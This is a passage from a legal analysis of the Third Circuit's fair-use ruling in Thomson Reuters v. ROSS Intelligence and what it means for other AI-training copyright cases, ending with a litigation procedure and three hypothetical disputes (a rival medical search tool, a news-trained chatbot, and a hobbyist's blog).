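Sag thinks that giving the fourth factor absolute primacy is "obviously in error". He cites three later Supreme Court decisions, which support him to different degrees. In *Campbell*, the Court told judges to explore all four factors and weigh the results together. Later that year, the judges in *Texaco* noticed that the Court had left out its earlier language about the fourth factor, and they concluded that it had apparently abandoned the idea that any factor comes first.

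*Google v. Oracle* also helps him. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Java code so that programmers could use familiar commands on Android phones. The Court began with the second factor, the nature of the work, and the code's functional character influenced the rest of its analysis. *Warhol* helps him less. It shows how much the first factor can matter, but that was the only factor before the Court, so the justices did not have to rank it against the fourth.

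But the Supreme Court has never expressly withdrawn its statement in *Harper & Row*, and lower courts keep repeating it. The federal appeals court in New York did so in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a case about free lending of scanned books, as did Judge Chhabria in *Kadrey*. Sag has the better reading of *Campbell*, because there would be little left to weigh together if one factor always came first. Even without a fixed rank, though, market harm can still be the most important factor in most cases.

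The Third Circuit's recent decisions fit that more flexible view. The court ruled for UpCodes even though the fourth factor was equivocal, which would be hard to explain if nothing could outweigh doubt about the market. In ROSS's case, Brinsa calls the first factor the heart of the opinion. The published accounts don't make clear whether the panel ranked the factors, and it had little reason to, because the first and fourth both favoured Thomson Reuters.

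### The public benefits ROSS claimed

A public benefit can offset some market harm. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court told lower courts to consider the public benefits the copying is likely to produce as well as the money the owner may lose.

ROSS told the Third Circuit that its use had "radically promoted scientific progress" and increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). Brinsa adds that ROSS warned a ruling for Thomson Reuters would stall the development of AI. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) describes a letter about national security that ROSS sent the court in March 2026. In it, ROSS cited Anthropic's new filings against the Defense Department as confirmation that the government relies heavily on AI models, which need training data.

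In 2025, Bibas considered public benefit as part of the fourth factor and gave it little weight. The judicial opinions were already public, and he thought ROSS could have created everything it took from Thomson Reuters itself or paid LegalEase to create it. He also thought enforcing copyright benefits the public, because the chance to earn money from their work encourages companies to develop good research tools.

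The Third Circuit was also unreceptive to the claim that the case was about the future of AI. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that new technology is often central to copyright cases and that the court regularly applies established principles to it. She quoted *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), in which the same court had applied copyright to the structure of a computer program.

ROSS also conflates the benefits of its search engine with the benefits of copying headnotes. Plain-language search may well have helped lawyers, but if ROSS could have built it from the free opinions, copying the headnotes only saved time and money. In *UpCodes*, the copying itself gave people the text of the law. The Third Circuit had support for valuing that highly. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) notes that the court pointed to a 2023 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington found fair use in a case brought by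 the same standards organisation.

Another problem with the access-to-justice claim is that ROSS advertised prices "in line with" Westlaw's, so people who couldn't afford Westlaw probably couldn't have afforded ROSS either. The government's need for AI models for national security has very little bearing on whether a legal search company had to copy headnotes.

### Whether the licensing finding is binding

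A holding is a court's decision on a legal point that was necessary to the result. In the Third Circuit, a panel's holding in a precedential opinion binds later panels, and normally only the full court or the Supreme Court can change it. Later panels may disregard dictum, which is a remark that was unnecessary to the result.

Like dictum, an alternative holding could be removed without changing the result. For example, a court might reject a claim both because the plaintiff sued too late and because the contract was void. Either ground would be enough, but under the Supreme Court's decision in *Woods v. Interstate Realty* (1949), neither is dictum. The Third Circuit took a similar approach to a related question in *Jean Alexander Cosmetics v. L'Oréal* (2006), a trademark dispute. It held that a party who loses on two grounds, each sufficient by itself, can't reargue either in a later lawsuit.

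That proviso makes it hard to call the licensing finding an alternative holding. The finding supported only one of the four factors the court weighed to reach its result. Even a statement that either market harm was enough would have settled only the fourth factor. The accounts by Brinsa and Mills don't show the court holding that lost licences alone would have defeated fair use.

The finding is not necessarily dictum. In *In re McDonald* (2000), a bankruptcy case about a second mortgage, the Third Circuit defined dictum as a statement that the court could have deleted without seriously damaging the basis for its holding, and that the judges may not have considered fully because it was peripheral.

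The licensing finding probably meets the first part, since ROSS would very likely have lost anyway. It meets the second less easily, because Thomson Reuters argued the point separately, ROSS and outside groups contested it, and Mills reports that the court gave reasons. Applying the deletion test strictly to fair use is also a problem. When several reasons support the same result, a lawyer can delete almost any one of them, and eventually only the outcome would be binding.

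A later panel should therefore treat the finding as more than a passing remark, but only on a narrow point. If Mills reports it correctly, the court decided that an owner can have a potential market for training data even though it has licensed nobody. The copier in that case was a direct competitor with a highly similar purpose. A publisher suing a developer that isn't a competitor could cite the finding to show that a market exists, but would still have to persuade the court that the lost fees outweigh whatever favours the developer.

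## Applying the ruling to other AI training cases

Most judges who will rule on AI training don't have to follow the Third Circuit. Its decisions bind the federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but the largest generative AI cases are in New York and California. Judges there may adopt the Third Circuit's reasoning if it convinces them, but they must follow their own appeals court on any point it has already decided.

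### Where the generative AI cases are

The largest of these cases is *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the Authors Guild, *The New York Times* and others. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. On November 6, Stein allowed outside groups and individuals to file 56 briefs.

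Judge Stein must follow the Second Circuit, which decided *Texaco*, *Bill Graham*, *HathiTrust* and *TVEyes*. Even after the Third Circuit's decision, he must apply *HathiTrust*, under which a lost licence fee counts as market harm only if the copy substitutes for the original. The Third Circuit's finding on licensing is most useful to a copyright owner that has never sold a licence, as Thomson Reuters had not for its headnotes. The *Times* has little need of that finding because it has licensed its journalism to Amazon.

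In California, the developers won on training in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Appeals from federal courts there go to the Ninth Circuit, which had not ruled on AI training when the Third Circuit issued the first appellate decision on it. The Ninth Circuit would also hear any appeal in Disney and Universal's Los Angeles suit against the image generator Midjourney. Record companies sued the music generator Suno in Boston, which is in the First Circuit.

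The reach of the ROSS decision depends partly on where copyright owners sue. Many AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit, and copyright owners can generally sue them there. But a judge can transfer the case to a more convenient court, which would usually apply its own circuit's reading of federal law.

The media company Ziff Davis sued OpenAI in Delaware in April 2025, and a judicial panel sent the case to Judge Stein in New York for pretrial proceedings. Under *Menowitz v. Brown* (1993), a judge in his position applies the Second Circuit's interpretation of federal law. If Stein's rulings don't end the case, it could return for trial to Delaware, where the ROSS decision is binding.

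### Rehearing, the Supreme Court and the remaining trial

ROSS is trying to overturn the decision. In early October it said it intended to go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). Days later it asked the Third Circuit to extend its deadline to November 3 for seeking rehearing en banc, by the court's active judges together instead of a panel of three. Thomson Reuters did not oppose the extension, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026).

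ROSS then filed its petition. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* quotes its argument that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question". The petition appeared to still be pending in early December.

Appeals courts seldom grant petitions for rehearing. Bibas is an active Third Circuit judge, but federal law bars him from hearing an appeal from his own ruling. If his colleagues agreed to rehear the case, they would ordinarily vacate the panel's opinion, which would then no longer be binding. Until the court acts on the petition, a lawyer who relies on the opinion should check that it still stands.

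If the Third Circuit denies rehearing, ROSS will have 90 days from the denial to petition the Supreme Court. The justices would have reasons to wait. They often prefer cases that have finished in the lower courts, and ROSS's has not. They also tend to take up a question after appeals courts have disagreed about it, and the Third Circuit was the first appeals court to decide this one.

The case in the US District Court for the District of Delaware is unfinished because the court granted only "most of" Thomson Reuters's motion on direct infringement. A jury may still have to consider more than 19,000 other headnotes, the Key Number System, the contract interference claim and the amount of damages.

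Thomson Reuters also has to choose how to present its copyright. Bibas found in his 2025 opinion (published by FindLaw) that registrations from 1981 to 2019 gave the company a valid copyright in Westlaw as a compilation. If the company tries the case on individual headnotes instead, a factual dispute about them remains.

Selling headnotes only as part of Westlaw helped Thomson Reuters define the market, but it may reduce the company's damages. Statutory damages require no proof of loss and start at $750 per work, so the minimum for 2,243 headnotes counted as separate works would be about $1.7 million. But the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work for this purpose, which could reduce the minimum to $750 for each compilation. ROSS has been out of business since 2021, so this may matter more to future defendants.

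### The Justice Department's statement

In September 2026 the US Justice Department told Judge Stein that using copyrighted texts to train generative tools shouldn't expose developers to broad infringement liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. ROSS, which had made its own national security argument in March, pointed the Third Circuit to the statement. Thomson Reuters replied that the department's position does not support ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The panel ruled against ROSS soon afterwards.

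Courts may find such a statement persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. This one also applied poorly to ROSS, because the department was defending generative tools and ROSS's search engine didn't generate text.

The government's support for AI developers is more relevant to the OpenAI litigation, but it could matter again if ROSS petitions the Supreme Court. The justices sometimes ask the solicitor general, who represents the government there, whether they should take a case. If asked, the government would have to decide whether its support extends to a company that copied a competitor's work to replace it.

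### Whether the ruling is limited to non-generative AI

Montgomery-Reeves noted in her statement of the facts that ROSS's system was non-generative. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court "went out of its way" to say this was not a generative AI case, and copyright lawyers expect pending cases to test the reasoning almost immediately.

The limit matters because a developer of generative AI has a better argument than ROSS on the first fair use factor but may have a weaker one on the fourth. A general language model can draft a contract or translate a letter, purposes far removed from those of most texts it trained on, so a court is more likely to find its training transformative. But the model can also produce text that competes with those texts, which ROSS's search engine could not do.

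The licensing reasoning doesn't obviously depend on whether the AI is generative. A publisher that sells permission to train charges for copying its text into a training set, which happens before the finished program is used. If Thomson Reuters lost a licensing fee, it would have lost the same fee had ROSS's program written its own answers. Most companies that buy training licences develop generative AI, so the evidence of a market is stronger in cases against these developers than it was against ROSS.

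The limit matters indirectly, because courts have excluded lost fees for transformative uses such as the training in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. But they exclude the fees because of the training's purpose, not the kind of output. An AI legal assistant that trained on headnotes and wrote research memos for law firms would be generative, yet it would serve the same purpose as Westlaw. Brinsa also reads the opinion this way, writing that the court cared what the model was for. On that reading, adding a text generator to its search engine would not have changed the outcome for ROSS.

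### How commentators and litigants have read the decision

In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) gives the Copyright Alliance's view. Those defendants do have reason to worry, because the court accepted a market for training data in which the owner has sold no licence and rejected ease as a reason for copying. A developer that copied a specialist database because that was quicker than commissioning its own examples would find it hard to justify the copying on other grounds. One that trained a general model on a large part of the written web has a better answer, since it couldn't have commissioned a replacement.

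The Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, says the court got merger wrong and did "a disservice to fair use". Merger determines how much text needs a fair use defence. If copyright covers a close paraphrase of a judge's sentence, it probably also covers many short summaries of scientific findings and news events, so more of what AI companies collect would be protected. Hendrix lists the Authors Alliance among the groups supporting OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, and the Copyright Alliance among those supporting the plaintiffs.

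In Hendrix's summary, OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models "learn" from works and don't reproduce them. That argument alone would not be enough in the Third Circuit, because ROSS lost even though its program also learned patterns from its examples and never showed a customer a headnote. The companies' stronger argument is that a general chatbot has a different purpose from a novel or a newspaper.

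*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), submitted to Judge Stein in support of neither party, is an early example of how lawyers use the ROSS decision. Sag argues that training a language model is highly transformative, and that copyright owners can't control licensing markets for transformative uses. He adds that licences bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, don't establish a broader market. He cites the ROSS decision only once, in a passage on whether developers obtained their material lawfully rather than in his argument about licensing markets. He may not see the decision as much of an obstacle on licensing.

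Sag also argues that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. The Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, told Stein that training licences are workable. Both claims could be true, because a developer can negotiate with a few hundred publishers much more easily than with everyone who has ever posted online.

The lost licences were only part of the case against ROSS, so Mills overstates the decision by reporting that AI training is not fair use whenever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. If an emerging market were enough to defeat fair use, Anthropic and Meta should have lost the 2025 rulings on training, because AI companies had already signed many large licensing deals.

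Before the ruling, Sterne Kessler predicted more cautiously that the Third Circuit might recognise an emerging market even if no established one existed. The published accounts support something close to that prediction, at least in a case against a direct competitor.

### A procedure for assessing a new case

It is safer to establish the governing law and the purpose of the copying before turning to the licensing market. A lawyer who starts with the market may spend months collecting contracts that the court then disregards.

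1. Work out which appeals court's decisions govern the case. Both sides should consider where it might go if a judge transfers it, and confirm that the ROSS opinion is still in force. A common mistake is to cite that opinion in New York as though it overrode *HathiTrust*.

2. Identify the protected works and prove the copying. The owner needs its registrations and a comparison between its text and the training data. The developer needs records of what it collected, when and from where. Neither should assume that a large data set means an equally large infringement, since Thomson Reuters has so far won on only about a tenth of the headnotes it complained of.

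3. Describe the use in one sentence, and keep to that description in every later step. The owner should look for advertisements, investor presentations and internal messages that name its product as a target. The developer should collect evidence of what customers do with its product and why it needed this particular text. The mistake here is to argue from the technology alone, because "training an AI" doesn't tell the court what the AI is for.

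4. Measure the effect on what the owner already sells. Cancelled subscriptions, exit surveys and forced price cuts all help the owner. The developer can show that its customers kept their old subscriptions, or train a second version of the model without the disputed text and compare the two. The usual mistake is to treat a plan to compete as proof of lost sales.

5. Look for a potential market. The owner should produce licences, price lists and requests it received, preferably from around the time of the copying. The developer should question likely buyers and examine what existing licence fees actually paid for. It shouldn't leave this step blank, as ROSS did. Owners often go wrong by citing deals for very different material, or by treating a legal settlement as a price.

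6. Decide whether the law counts the lost fee. The owner should identify buyers who would pay for the same purpose as the original's, and the developer should show that its own purpose is different. The common mistake is to stop at proof that a market exists.

7. Weigh all four factors and the public benefit. The owner should show what would happen if many companies copied in the same way. The developer has the burden of proof and should be able to say what the public gained from the copying itself, as opposed to the product. Lawyers go wrong here by adding up the factors like votes, or by counting one customer twice, as both a cancelled subscription and an unpaid licence.

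The third step probably has the most influence on the result. Baker Botts' *Third Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Ross v. Reuters* (2026) reports that Judge Bove described ROSS during the argument both as using the headnotes as a "cheat sheet" for public opinions it could have analysed itself and as using them to train a "materially different" technology. Both descriptions fit the same facts, but the first leads to a finding of unfair use, while the second gives the developer a chance of showing fair use.

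### A rival search tool

Suppose a publisher sells hospitals a database of medical research, with short summaries written by its editors. A start-up copies 50,000 of the summaries to train a search engine, which it advertises to the same hospitals as a replacement for the database. The publisher sues in Delaware.

This is close to ROSS's case, and the Third Circuit's decision is binding. The first factor favours the publisher because both products help doctors find research. The start-up's best early argument is that some summaries state a scientific finding in almost the only way possible, so copyright doesn't protect them. That could remove many summaries from the case, but probably not all 50,000.

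Now suppose 40 hospitals that had each been paying the publisher $50,000 a year switch. The publisher has lost $2 million a year, but the copying may not have caused all of that loss. The start-up could hire doctors to write new training examples and rebuild the search engine. If the second version works equally well but would have reached the market nine months later, the copying accounts for nine months of lost subscriptions, or $1.5 million. If the second version never works well enough to sell, the copying may account for the whole loss.

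The start-up needs this calculation more than the publisher does, because it has the burden of proof.

The licensing claim adds little unless the publisher can name customers other than rivals, such as a hospital group that wants to train a search tool for its own doctors. Even without such a customer, the publisher would probably win in Delaware and have a good chance in New York or California, because its case doesn't depend on licence fees. If the start-up's product wrote its own summaries, little would change, except that the publisher could then try to show that those summaries replaced its editors' work.

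### A chatbot trained on news that publishers license

In a second case, a developer trains a general chatbot on a newspaper's archive without permission. The newspaper sells training licences to other AI companies and sues in New York.

If the developer both trains its model on old articles and fetches today's articles to answer users' questions about the news, the lawyers should first separate the two uses. *Warhol* requires a court to examine the particular use in dispute, and copying that is fair for one purpose may be unfair for another. Fetching today's articles is much closer to what the newspaper sells.

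Two federal judges have considered this kind of training highly transformative, though their rulings do not bind Judge Stein. The newspaper should therefore ask for the chatbot's usage records and look for conversations in which readers got an article, or something close to one, without visiting its site. A drop in visits from search engines would be weaker evidence, because readers may have left for other reasons. The developer should test the chatbot with the questions people ordinarily ask it, since a few passages that the newspaper's lawyers obtained with elaborate prompts do little to show what ordinary readers get.

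The newspaper can easily prove that a licensing market exists, but it may have trouble showing what AI companies are paying for. Suppose a company pays it $10 million a year, and the contract assigns $8 million to displaying current articles and $2 million to training. Only the $2 million is evidence of a price for training, and even that may partly pay for clean, well-organised files. If the contract gives a single price, drafts and emails from the negotiations may show how the parties valued each part.

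In New York, *HathiTrust* probably prevents a court from counting even the $2 million unless the chatbot substitutes for the newspaper. Evidence that readers stopped needing the newspaper would therefore help it more than having many licensees. In Delaware, the newspaper could cite the ROSS decision, but only to show that a market exists, which it can already prove. It would still have to persuade the court to count a lost fee against a developer whose purpose was very different from the newspaper's.

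The developer has the better case on training alone. The newspaper has a considerably better chance if the records show that the chatbot regularly gave readers close copies of its articles. This prediction is less certain than the one about the search tool, because no appeals court had decided such a case when the Third Circuit ruled.

News publishers also have claims that don't depend on the licensing argument. According to Mills, Canadian publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2026 accused it of circumventing technological protection, which US law treats separately from infringement.

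### A chatbot trained on a personal blog

Finally, suppose a retired mechanic in Pennsylvania has written 300 blog posts about repairing old bicycles. The posts are free to read and earn a few hundred dollars a year from advertising. Nobody has ever asked the mechanic for a licence, including a developer that copies the blog along with millions of other sites to train a general chatbot.

The developer shouldn't rely only on the mechanic's lack of a licensee, since Thomson Reuters had none either. But Thomson Reuters could point to ROSS's request for a license and to its own AI training, and the mechanic has nothing similar. He would need evidence that AI companies pay people like him, perhaps through a blogging platform or a collecting society. Reddit's deal with Google shows that a company may pay for amateurs' posts in bulk, but not that it would pay for one person's posts or that the person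 would receive the money.

His existing market is advertising. He may lose visitors who now ask the chatbot how to adjust an old gear, but copyright protects his wording, not the method. If the chatbot repeated his posts nearly word for word, he would have a much better claim.

The developer would probably win, mainly because its purpose is so different from the blog's and any harm from copying the wording is small. The developer should still offer evidence on both markets, since it has the burden of proof and the Third Circuit's decision binds the court.

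The mechanic must also register his copyright before he can sue, and if he registers only after the copying, he can't claim statutory damages for it. He would then have to prove his actual loss or the developer's profits from the infringement. One accepted measure of loss is the fee he could reasonably have charged, as the federal appeals court in New York held in *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), about a designer whose eyewear appeared in a clothing advertisement without his permission. Relying on that fee is no longer circular, because by then the court has already decided that the developer needed a licence. But with no past sales and no offers, the mechanic would have very little evidence of what that licence was worth.
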